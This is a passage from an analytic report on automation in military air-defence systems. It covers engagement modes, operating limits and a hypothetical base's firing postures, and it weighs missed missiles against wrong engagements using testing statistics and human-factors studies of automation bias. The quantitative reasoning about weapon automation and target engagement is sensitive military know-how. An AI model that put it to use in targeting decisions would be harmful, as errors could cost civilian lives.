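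For a gun of this kind, that authorisation often has to come in advance. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists the Dutch Goalkeeper, a similar gun, with a range of 2 km and a reaction time of five to six seconds. A missile at 300 m/s covers 2 km in less than seven seconds. The officer who needs eight seconds per approval could approve firing at one missile while it was still farther out, but she would not have time to approve each of several arriving close together, so her main decision is whether to have the gun switched on.

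The French Crotale NG, a short-range missile system from 1990, has been adapted for use against drones. Its maker, Thales, announced in 2018 that it had added a thermal camera for the Finnish forces so that an operator can tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, which may not be possible with radar alone. The system performs every step from detection to tracking automatically and takes about six seconds to respond. Watts and Bode conclude that the operator has only a time-restricted veto, but the evidence they quote doesn't support this. It describes an operator who can override the software's choice of sensor, which is different from stopping a shot, and it doesn't mention who fires.

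### The orders around the machine

A crew that has chosen a mode still needs to know which targets it may engage. Rules of engagement cover this in general, and commanders revise them as a conflict changes. Air-defence crews also work under a weapons control status, a short order that a commander can change by radio. American and NATO forces use three:

- **Weapons hold:** the crew may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
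- **Weapons tight:** the crew may fire only at targets identified as hostile.
- **Weapons free:** the crew may fire at any target not identified as friendly.

A climbing aircraft that gives no coded reply is safe under "weapons hold" and "weapons tight", unless someone mistakes it for an attacker. Under "weapons free", the crew may shoot it down because nobody has shown that it is friendly. The legal presumption that an airliner is civilian when its status is in doubt still applies, so a commander should order "weapons free" only where civilian aircraft can't be flying, or for tracks that don't resemble any civilian aircraft. The commander can apply a status to one class of target, such as ballistic missiles, and keep the others under a stricter one.

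The status and the mode are independent. Under "weapons free" in semi-automatic mode, an officer may approve shots at unidentified tracks one by one. In automatic mode, the battery fires at any track labelled hostile even under "weapons tight", and if identification is also automatic, no person has confirmed the label. "Weapons tight" sounds cautious but may therefore do little to protect the airliner.

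An area air-defence commander holds engagement authority for a whole region and decides how much to delegate. Under centralised control, a higher headquarters approves each engagement. Under decentralised control, the unit engages within its orders and headquarters intervenes only to stop a shot. Headquarters usually knows more about which friendly aircraft are flying and which battery is firing at which target, so central approval can prevent wrong engagements and wasted interceptors. But it takes time and requires a working radio link. A unit that loses contact keeps the right to defend itself and otherwise follows its last orders, so those orders must still be safe to follow an hour later.

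Navies have a similar chain. The U.S. Naval Institute's *CWC Revisited* (1986) describes how the officer in tactical command of a group of ships had for decades delegated air defence to a specialist commander, call sign "Alpha Whiskey". In the late 1970s Captain Stuart Landersman extended the idea to other kinds of naval warfare, to put an experienced officer in charge of each.

The U.S. Navy's *Battle Orders*, an undated training slide, tells captains to state in writing how much latitude the tactical action officer has to release weapons. It also recommends planned responses for a sudden change from peace to combat. Another Navy slide, *Battle Group Operations*, describes numbered weapon postures. In postures 1 to 3, operators must take further steps before any weapon can fire, which protects against accidents but delays the response to a surprise attack.

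### The operating limits and their costs

Each operating limit lowers the risk of a wrong engagement and gives up some protection.

A crew can limit the area in which the system fires automatically, either by distance from the base or ship or by bearing. The interceptor from the earlier calculations flies at 600 m/s, has a 0.7 chance of a hit and can intercept no closer than 2 km. If the radar needs 5 seconds to check each result, a battery that may fire at a 300 m/s missile from 20 km away can take three shots in turn, while one that must wait until the missile is 10 km away can take two. If the shots are independent, the shorter limit raises the chance that the missile gets through from 2.7% to 9%. But it also leaves the crew less sky to check. An airliner at 150 m/s can enter the smaller zone within two minutes only from within 28 km, compared with 38 km for the larger one.

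A time limit switches the mode off unless someone renews it. This addresses Bode and Watts's concern that, in an automatic mode, the surroundings may change and the system may fire many times before a person next intervenes. Shorter limits take more of an officer's attention. In a 30-minute raid, she has to check the situation about 15 times with a two-minute limit, but only about three times with a ten-minute limit. If she renews 20 seconds late, a missile flying at 300 m/s comes 6 km closer while the mode is off.

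The **target profile** describes the tracks that the mode may engage, for example those that are fast, low and closing. A minimum speed of 200 m/s excludes helicopters, light aircraft and airliners on final approach (about 70 m/s). It also excludes the propeller drone (50 m/s) and the jet-powered drone (100 m/s). Lowering the minimum to 90 m/s would include the jet-powered drone, but also many airliners that have just taken off. With a minimum of 40 m/s, the mode would cover almost everything that flies, and only the other conditions would protect civilian aircraft.

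A cap on the **number of shots** limits the damage if the software is wrong. Montgomery quotes a reporter with a Patriot unit in Iraq who described operators seeing missiles on their screens that did not exist. An automatic battery without a cap could fire all its interceptors at these false tracks. But if twelve real missiles arrive, a cap of eight shots leaves four without an interceptor. On average, 6.4 missiles then get through, compared with 3.6 if the battery fires one shot at each.

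**Protected corridors** are routes in which the mode may not fire by itself. Bode and Watts describe how air-defence systems compare a track with engagement zones that take account of the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. A corridor 10 km wide that leads straight to a base covers about 8% of the horizon at a range of 20 km and 15% at 10 km. A person must approve firing at any missile that flies through it. If the corridor has a minimum height, the battery can still fire by itself at tracks near the surface. The corridor protects only aircraft that stay inside it, and a damaged fighter may not be able to.

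### One base in three postures

A hypothetical air base is on a coast, with a civilian airport 40 km inland. The base has a battery with 24 interceptors, a larger stock of cheap drone interceptors, and two automatic guns with a range of 2 km. The software can treat each class of track differently. The settings below are illustrative and do not come from any force's orders.

| Setting | Quiet watch | Heightened alert | Mass raid |
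|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | No attack expected, normal air traffic | Attack possible within hours, less air traffic | Attack under way, civilian flights stopped |
| Weapons control status | Hold | Tight | Free for missiles that fit the profile, tight for the rest |
| Identification | By an officer | Software proposes, an officer confirms | Automatic for tracks that fit the profile, by an officer for the rest |
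| Battery's engagement mode | Semi-automatic | Semi-automatic | Automatic for tracks that fit the profile, semi-automatic for the rest |
| Guns | Locked | Automatic towards the sea | Automatic in all directions outside the corridor |
| Area of automatic fire | None | 2 km, guns only | 20 km over the sea, 10 km over land |
| Time | None | 30 minutes, renewable | 10 minutes, renewable |
| Target profile | None | Faster than 200 m/s, below 100 m and closing | The same, plus ballistic missiles |
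| Automatic shots | None | Five bursts from each gun | 16 interceptors, then a person must renew; no cap on the guns |
| Protected corridors | All air routes | All air routes | The return route for friendly aircraft |
| Engagement authority | Area commander, except in self-defence | Battery commander for missiles and drones, area commander for crewed aircraft | Officer on watch for missiles and drones, area commander for crewed aircraft |

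In quiet watch, the airport's traffic is the main concern and the battery does not fire without approval. This is safe for airliners but leaves the base exposed to a first strike. If the crew needs 45 seconds to unlock the guns and get permission, a missile that appears at 27.6 km and flies at 300 m/s will have covered almost half the distance by then.

On heightened alert, the guns can fire without approval within set limits, because they engage targets too late for approval to be practical. The battery still needs an officer's approval, and the officer can use the hours before an attack to learn which flights are still due. The guns' short range makes a mistake less likely, but a friendly jet flying low and fast over the beach would match their target profile. Pilots and whoever plans their return route need to know this.

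Suppose that 16 missiles and 40 propeller drones arrive from the sea. In the mass-raid posture, the battery automatically fires one interceptor at each missile, and on average 4.8 missiles survive. This uses up the automatic shots, but the officer has about 27 seconds to renew them while the interceptors fly and the radar checks the results. If she does, the remaining eight interceptors reduce the average to about 1.5, which the guns must deal with. A cap that is reached when the battery would pause anyway therefore weakens the defence little if someone is ready to renew it.

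The drones stay outside the profile, so she approves those shots herself. At 8 seconds each, 40 approvals take 320 seconds, and she has 497 by the earlier calculation. She has time for this because the battery handles the missiles. Keeping drones outside the profile also means that a person assesses a helicopter returning with wounded soldiers, which flies at roughly the speed of a drone. One officer could not keep up with 100 drones. The base would then have to add officers, let her approve drones in groups, or widen the profile and accept the danger to the helicopter.

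### Has the operator's role narrowed?

In these postures, people make fewer decisions about individual targets as the attack grows. Bode and Watts argue that air defence as a whole has moved in this direction over several decades. They catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 short-range systems, 11 that defend a wider area and six against ballistic missiles. For each, they recorded upgrades, automatic functions, the time from detection to engagement in automatic mode, and the number of targets the system can track or engage at once. They also studied in detail four systems involved in shooting down airliners or friendly aircraft.

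Bode and Watts found that successive upgrades had handed more tasks to machines and left operators with a small but very demanding role. Several short-range systems respond in about six seconds. The Russian S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten and can engage up to 36 targets at once. An operator who does little for hours must suddenly understand such an engagement well enough to stop it. Bode and Watts conclude that human control over some of these decisions has become "meaningless", and that states have come to accept this without debating it.

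The catalogue is convincing evidence of the trend in equipment, but weaker evidence of what crews do. It relies on public sources, including manufacturers' brochures, and rules of engagement are secret. Bode and Watts acknowledge that crews may never use some of the automatic functions. Aegis, for example, can fire by itself, but the Navy normally prevents it from doing so, according to Montgomery. A response time of six seconds is also the time the machine needs, and an officer may already have been watching the track for a minute. The four detailed cases are more informative about operators, but Bode and Watts chose them because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often crews supervise successfully.

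Defenders of automatic modes can reply that a human still makes the decision, but earlier, when the commander sets the system's limits. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accepts a version of this argument for the Phalanx and Iron Dome. The argument is largely right for the mass raid on the base. The decision to leave drones out of the profile protects the helicopter more than an officer who has a few seconds to veto each shot.

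Bode and Watts answer that the results can still be unpredictable even though people set the parameters, and that control at the moment of use matters most. They say an operator must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, must understand the situation, and must be able to question the machine's choices. The person who sets the limits needs to understand the system and the situation just as much. Montgomery's interviews suggest that Aegis crews sometimes don't understand how the system selects targets, even though they write the rules themselves.

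Part of the decision is made even further from the battle, before a force fields the system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, an American group that advocates AI regulation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is fielded, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. This understates what crews can change, since an Aegis ship's officers rewrite their doctrine statements for each region. But they can write rules only about things the system measures. If its sensors can't distinguish a drone from a helicopter, no limit on target type will separate them, and the commander has to protect the helicopter by giving it a flight corridor, shrinking the area where the system may fire or requiring a person's approval to engage.

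## Testing the settings and comparing their errors

A commander choosing between two settings has to weigh the extra missiles that the more automatic one stops against the wrong engagements it may add. Which setting is better depends largely on how many missiles and harmless aircraft are in the sky.

### Weighing leakers against wrong engagements

Let N be the number of hostile tracks the commander expects and M the number of non-hostile ones. L is the loss from one leaker and W the loss from one wrong engagement. More automation is the better choice when

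N × (fall in leaker rate) × L > M × (rise in wrong-engagement rate) × W

The leaker rate is the share of hostile tracks that get through. The wrong-engagement rate is the share of non-hostile tracks that the system fires at.

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose switching the air base's battery from approved shots to automatic fire cuts leakers from 25% to 5% and raises wrong engagements from 0.5% to 2%. In a mass raid, the crew expects 40 hostile tracks and two non-hostile ones. On a quiet watch, it expects 200 non-hostile tracks and a 1% chance of one hostile track, so N is 0.01.

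| | Mass raid | Quiet watch |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks (N) | 40 | 0.01 |
| Non-hostile tracks (M) | 2 | 200 |
| Leakers that automatic fire avoids | 8 | 0.002 |
| Wrong engagements that it adds | 0.03 | 3 |
| Automatic fire is better if | W is less than 267 times L | L is more than 1,500 times W |

Automatic fire is the right choice in the raid but not on the quiet watch, even though the system and its error rates are the same in both columns. A force that had to set one level of automation permanently would get one of the two situations badly wrong, which is the main argument for an adjustable level.

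*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the term "label shift" for this kind of change, in which the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same. The battery would hit almost only hostile objects in the raid and almost only harmless ones on the quiet watch. A single accuracy figure from a test range does not show this difference.

At the invented error rate of 0.5%, crews who approve every shot would still fire at one harmless aircraft per quiet watch, so real crews must do far better. If W equals L, automatic fire is worthwhile on the quiet watch only if it raises the wrong-engagement rate by less than 1 in 100,000. Operating limits help by reducing M. If corridors and a target profile leave only four of the 200 tracks open to automatic fire, it adds 0.06 wrong engagements instead of 3, but that is still 30 extra wrong engagements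 for every leaker avoided.

The formula is less helpful in intermediate cases. On heightened alert, with two hostile tracks and 30 non-hostile ones, automatic fire avoids 0.4 leakers and adds 0.45 wrong engagements. The choice depends on W and L, and on rates that nobody is likely to know that precisely. L can also change during a battle, since the hit that disables a ship does far more harm than the one before it.

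In Iraq in 2003, Patriots faced nine missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights, which gives real values for N and M. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, judged at least eight of the nine engagements successful. Patriots also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people. Suppose that crews approving every shot would have spared both aircraft but, to be generous to automatic operation, would have missed all nine missiles. Automatic operation then avoided nine leakers and added two wrong engagements, so it was better only if W was less than 4.5 times L. If the crews would have stopped six of the missiles, the limit falls to 1.5 times L. L may have looked very high beforehand, since the coalition feared chemical warheads.

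The board recommended giving operators more control. Patriot still has an automatic mode, but the Army still does not use it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Leaving the mode off is sensible where friendly aircraft outnumber missiles by thousands to one. It is harder to justify in a raid like the one in the table, so keeping the mode available also makes sense.

### Objections to the comparison

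The formula measures the deaths of sailors and passengers on the same scale, which many people reject. The passengers have no part in the war, and the commander would kill them herself, whereas the attacker kills the sailors. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, holding that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground.

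A commander can take this objection seriously and still compare the settings, because she only has to judge whether W is above or below the break-even point. If she thinks shooting down an airliner is 100 times as bad as letting one missile through, automatic fire is still better in the raid. If she thinks no number of missiles could justify any risk to an airliner, she can't approve shots by hand either, since crews also make mistakes. The German case was different because the government would have known that passengers were on board. The objection is strongest on heightened alert, where a modest change in W reverses the result and there is no agreed way to choose W.

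The law also rules out some options before anyone does the sum, so the formula can only help her choose among lawful settings.

### How many trials a rate requires

If a team runs n independent trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3/n, not zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A rate above the bound would produce at least one error in more than 95% of tests of n trials.

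The team therefore needs about 600 error-free trials to show that the wrong-engagement rate is below 0.5%, or about 950 trials in total if one error occurs. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, the figure from the quiet watch, it needs 300,000 error-free trials.

Live firings can't supply such numbers. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported that Patriot interceptors hit all nine targets in flight tests in fiscal year 2016. Its 2017 and 2018 reports added five and two more hits, with no misses. Sixteen straight hits are still compatible with a failure rate of 17%. The tests also can't show how often Patriot would engage something it shouldn't, because every target was meant to be shot at, and only one was a fixed-wing aircraft.

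Evidence about wrong engagements has to come from simulators, recorded tracks, or running the software on ordinary air traffic with the launchers disconnected. At 200 tracks per watch, the air base could record 600 in three watches. But these tracks may not be independent trials. If they cover 60 regular flights ten times each, and the software always gives the same flight the same label, the team has only 60 independent trials and the upper bound is 5%.

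The team must also decide what counts as a trial. In Iraq, Patriots shot down one coalition aircraft for about every 20,000 flights. But the Defense Science Board pointed out that with some 60 batteries deployed, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so the rate per observation was roughly one in a million. Either figure may be valid, but M in the formula must use the same unit as the rate.

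An average over many kinds of object can hide a bad result for one of them. In *Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar* (2026), a radar system detected 87% of small drones overall, but with a clear line of sight its detection rate ranged from 60% for the smallest type to 97% for another. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, lists other conditions a system should withstand, including new target types, changes of sensor, partly hidden objects and jamming. Testing five kinds of aircraft in four kinds of weather, with and without jamming, makes 40 combinations, which would require 24,000 clean trials at 600 per combination.

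### Target recognition under changed conditions

Published tests of learned recognition models often use ground vehicles and small drones. They can't provide error rates for an anti-missile battery, but they show how much worse a model that tested well can perform when conditions change.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) examined models that identify vehicles in radar images. On an old benchmark of ten military vehicles, a model scored 99%. A model trained on the same images with the vehicles blanked out still scored 73%, against 10% for guessing. It had learned to recognise the ground around each vehicle. On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, a model scored 96.8% in the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% in new ones. Removing the background raised its score in new scenes to 30.8%. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the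 background even more.

In many of the errors behind a score of 22.8%, the model would confuse one harmless truck with another, so the score doesn't mean that a weapon using the model would make wrong engagements 77% of the time. A commander needs to know how often a model mistakes a protected object for a target, which an overall score across 40 types doesn't measure.

Shaya's results for vehicles missing from the training set are more worrying. In one test, the radar looked down at an angle 45° steeper than in the nearest training images. When no vehicle type had training images at the new angle, the model identified 22.4% correctly. When 30 of the 40 types had such images, its score on the remaining ten fell to 9.0%, and it labeled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30. The model had apparently learned to associate the angle with the types it had seen there. For a crew, the system would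 work well on most vehicles and misidentify the rest without indicating any uncertainty. Shaya proposes sending an image to an analyst when the library has nothing close to its angle, which is practical because the angle is known.

Rare objects cause a similar problem in the air. *AirGuard* (2026) describes a scheme that tells drones from birds by their radio echoes. The scheme was more than 98% accurate on every type when its training data covered them all. After training on only two drone types and two bird species, it recognised 66.8% of the echoes from a six-rotor drone and 4.5% of those from an electric vertical take-off aircraft. An air-defence crew could face the same problem with a rare ambulance aircraft that never appeared in a test.

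In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained seven versions of a widely used detector to find drones in thermal camera images. One version missed 22% of drones against the sky and 64% against buildings, and it sometimes mistook aircraft for drones. The version with the fewest misses overall missed 42% of drones, and 37% of its detections were false. Another missed 54%, but only 3% of its detections were false. This version may let more drones through but cause fewer wrong engagements, and a buyer can use the formula to compare the two.

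Lenhard and colleagues counted misses in single video frames, so their figures overstate how many drones would escape a system that watches continuously. Misses in successive frames aren't independent, because a drone that blends into a warm wall in one frame will probably blend into it in the next. A detector that misses 64% of the time would therefore miss ten frames in a row more often than the 1% or so expected if misses were independent.

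Tests on clear images can also overstate how much extra training will help a model in bad weather. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested models on photographs of 18 military vehicle types, some covered with simulated snow. Light additional training raised one model's accuracy on clear images from 55.6% to 88.0%. Its robustness score for snow, which is its average accuracy over all amounts of snow as a share of its accuracy on clear images, fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of 30% before the training and 32% after it, so almost none of the 32-point gain on clear images carried over to snow. The simulated snow was grey dots and the test used a few hundred images, so real snow could give different results.

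Comparisons between products can be unreliable when the systems will be used in conditions that differ from the test. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of landmine detection, found that the ranking of the detectors changed between familiar and new conditions. A navy that tests competing systems on only one coast could therefore buy the one that performs worse on another coast.

### Jamming, decoys, shared errors and updates

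The 3/n bound holds only if the battle resembles the trials. The weather may match on average, but an enemy looks for conditions in which the defence performs badly and repeats them. A system with a 0.5% error rate across mixed conditions could have a much higher rate under one kind of jamming. Testers should report the worst result they find as well as the average, and let a skilled opposing team choose some of the conditions.

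Firing at a decoy doesn't count as a wrong engagement, because a decoy is neither friendly nor protected, but it uses up an interceptor and may let a real missile through later. A test that presents targets one at a time will miss this effect, so testers can measure the leaker rate for a raid only by simulating the whole raid with a limited magazine.

A safeguard that combines several checks can fail more often than expected when their errors have a common cause. Suppose the battery fires only if the flight profile and the coded radio query both indicate an attacker, and that each check is wrong about 2% of harmless aircraft. If the errors are independent, both checks are wrong for about 1 harmless aircraft in 2,500. But a damaged jet may fly oddly and have a broken transponder, so both checks can fail together. In Iraq, according to the Defense Science Board, the coded query system performed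 very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Testers who assumed a working transponder would have missed the problem.

A software update weakens the evidence from earlier trials. The old results still have some value if engineers changed only a symbol's colour, but a retrained recognition model can make new mistakes on objects the old one handled well. If a maker updates the model monthly, the team may need 600 new clean trials each month. The team can replay stored tracks cheaply, but a model tuned on those tracks will do better on them than on new ones, so the team should keep some recordings that the engineers never see.

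### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers many of these problems. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must look for unexpected behaviour. After the first operational tests, further software changes need testing to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. Each new or revised operating state needs its own tests when DOT&E directs. The owner must also watch for changes in the surroundings that call for more testing, so moving a battery from a desert to a busy coast could require new trials even if the software stayed the same.

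The department counts jamming, decoys, human error and unexpected battlefield situations as possible causes of failure. Weapons must keep the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still doing their job. This is an official version of the comparison between W and L, but the directive gives no acceptable rate or number of trials and leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to officials.

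Scharre (2023), an analyst at CNAS, noticed that the department used to require testing to "ensure" that weapons work as intended and now requires it to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. He called this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no finite number of trials can guarantee that a weapon will work as intended. But "sufficient" has no number attached, so a reviewer can't tell whether 60 error-free trials are enough or a programme needs 6,000.

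*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that staff cuts in 2025 had reduced the capacity of DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, to oversee the testing of 173 weapon programmes. Some staff had to oversee weapons outside their expertise, and they warned that forces could receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. GAO later surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. Ten officials are too few to represent 300 projects, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. But without monitoring after deployment, nobody will know whether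 the error rates measured on the test range still hold.

Some newer rules are stricter. Since September 2026, a person has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record which models and important datasets they used. These records would help testers decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

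Pentagon officials also want to rely more on results from the field. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that they wrote in an October 2026 letter about a programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to expand. Combat is a good test of whether a system stops missiles, because a raid presents many of them, but a poor test of whether it spares non-hostile aircraft. After five raids like the one in the table, a battery would have met 200 hostile tracks but only ten non-hostile ones. Even if it made no errors on those ten, the result would rule out only error rates above 26%.

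## Keeping human supervision effective during an attack

In the air base's mass-raid posture, the battery fires automatically at tracks that fit the profile, and the last safeguard against a wrong engagement is an officer who can veto the shot. She can protect an airliner only if she has time to look at the track, information that could change her mind, another way to deal with the target, and the authority to refuse.

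To test the software's judgement that a track is hostile, the supervisor needs separate information, such as the track's height, its coded reply or the flight schedule. The hostile symbol on her screen only repeats the software's judgement.

A supervising officer will rarely stop a shot if that means a possible missile flies on unopposed. She would refuse a shot more readily if she could hold that engagement for 20 seconds while the others continue, or leave the target to the guns. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence publication, describes a "triage trap" in which software determines which alternatives a commander sees. Even a very sceptical officer can't choose an option that never appears on her screen, so this problem is different from trusting software too much.

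The article blames institutions more than software, because doctrine, command climate and how superiors evaluate officers determine whether those officers treat using their judgement as a duty or a hindrance. Officers who expect an inquiry whenever an attacking weapon gets through, but none after a shot the system recommended, have a strong reason not to use their right to refuse.

### Twenty engagements in a minute

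Suppose a battery announces 20 engagements in 60 seconds, each with a ten-second veto window. One supervisor has an average of 3 seconds for each. The table shows how many engagements she can check if she is more thorough and spends 8 or 20 seconds on each, the times used in the earlier calculations.

| What she does with each track | Time per track | Tracks checked in 60 s | Tracks not checked |
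|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the label, height and speed | 3 s | 20 | 0 |
| Also compares the label with the course and coded reply | 8 s | 7 | 13 |
| Also tries the radio and the flight schedule | 20 s | 3 | 17 |

In three seconds, the operator may notice that a track labelled a sea-skimming missile is at 3,000 m and climbing, but she can't find out that an airliner left late. If she takes 8 seconds per track, in no particular order, and one of the 20 tracks is an airliner, she has a 35% chance of checking it before time runs out.

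The windows also overlap. With a new announcement every 3 seconds, three or four are open at any moment. If she spends 20 seconds checking the airliner, its window closes halfway through, and six or seven other engagements go ahead without her looking at them.

She would do better to stop the doubtful shot first and investigate afterwards. A missile at 300 m/s comes 6 km closer in 20 seconds. Under the earlier assumptions, a battery that first fires when the missile is 14 km away still has time for three successive shots, the same number as from 20 km, so mistakenly holding fire for 20 seconds at 20 km does little harm. When the missile is 10 km away or closer, there is much less time to recover from such a mistake.

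### Why a supervisor with enough time can still fail

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its quality justifies. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice, as when a supervisor lets the battery fire at a mislabelled airliner. It can also lead a person to miss a problem because the system gave no warning, as when a supervisor overlooks a missile that the software never marked. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues treat these as separate failures and call the second complacency.

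Attention also fades when little happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours to spot rare double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Air defence involves similarly long watches. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) lists long stable periods, monotony, fatigue and boredom among the causes of complacency in crews who supervise weapons.

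Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. An officer loses this awareness when a machine does the work that used to keep her informed. She may see a fourteenth engagement appear on her screen without knowing whether a friendly helicopter has landed.

Better software can make these problems worse. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has watched the software label thousands of tracks correctly has good reason to trust it, so she is less likely to look closely at the rare track it gets wrong.

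### Experiments on supervision and advice

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people an expert system to help with a navigation task, varied how much control people kept, and then made the system fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely declined because people went from actively working out the answer to passively receiving it. Keeping more control reduced this loss of awareness.

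*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight experiment involving weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but they still released the weapon than they did under full automation. Giving supervisors a decision to make may therefore keep them alert, though it also takes up their time.

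Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer's recommendations improve decisions about redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles. The US Navy was designing a version that controllers could redirect in flight, with up to 128 missiles in one strike. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* describes how they trained 70 engineering students for about an hour and a half, excluded six who failed a quiz, and asked the rest to choose which missile to send to a new target. The students used printed sheets instead of a working system. Some sheets showed just the data, and others also marked the computer's suggestions. Cummings reported in 2004 that correct suggestions made decisions faster but wrong ones made them less accurate. She and Guerlain kept automation of the final choice to a minimum, partly because a controller may know things the program doesn't, such as that another target will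 soon appear.

Ericka Rovira and colleagues (2007) tested how wrong advice affected 18 people matching weapons to enemy targets in a simulated command task. Some decision aids only organised the information, while others recommended an engagement. When the aids were usually right, an occasional wrong recommendation reduced accuracy more than wrongly organised information did. With less reliable aids, both kinds of error reduced accuracy. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to let users inspect the raw data.

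In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a measure rises with the degree of automation.

| Measure | All studies that recorded it | Studies that moved from analysing information to choosing actions |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 | 0.68 |
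| Performance after it fails and people take over | −0.34 | −0.90 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | Not given |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | Not given |

More automation improved performance while it worked but made it worse when the automation failed. The harm was greatest when the machine began to choose the action, which in air defence means assigning weapons or authorising the shot. The −0.90 figure is less solid than it looks, because only two of the six studies that included this shift seem to have measured how people performed after taking over.

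Some individual studies also found the opposite. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber found that awareness and workload both tended to rise with automation. In all but four of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. A crew defending a base has training, colleagues and far more to lose than a student in a laboratory, which could make it better or worse at supervising. The general pattern still gives a commander a reason to test how her own crew performs when the software is wrong, instead of assuming that the crew will do as well as it normally does.

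### Studies of AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The pictures hid some of these features partly or completely. An AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, which could be wrong, and participants could change their answer.

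People switched to follow AI advice in 23% of the rounds that included it. The estimated chance of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% among those with more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. People also switched more often in harder rounds, when a supervisor's judgement would matter most.

This evidence is more about reliance than error, because the main measure counts a switch whether the advice was right or wrong. Many participants also had good reason to take advice, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five when practising without a time limit, barely better than guessing.

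In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Only about half of these trials contained wrong advice, so when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it roughly 8% of the time and the comparison group roughly 18%. Cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this information had little effect on the comparison group.

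Training may explain the difference, but the survey can't establish that because the cadets also differed from the public in other ways. They had chosen a military career, knew more about AI and answered three years later. They were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%, although the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

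Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they treat as a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust software less than it deserves. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, giving the cadet no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but they report 516 trials. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, there would be about 524 trials with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet.

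*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides better evidence of distrust. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, the study built a close copy of an AI targeting aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's advice reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

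These results make it hard to argue that soldiers simply do what software tells them. But the results concern strikes, where rejecting a recommendation usually means losing an opportunity, whereas an air-defence officer who rejects a correct warning may lose the ship. People in an experiment also know that nobody will die and that researchers are studying their choices. The findings are consistent with each other if people become cautious when they can see the harm a strike would do, and rely on the machine when the task is hard and they have only seconds.

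### Approval in name in Ukraine

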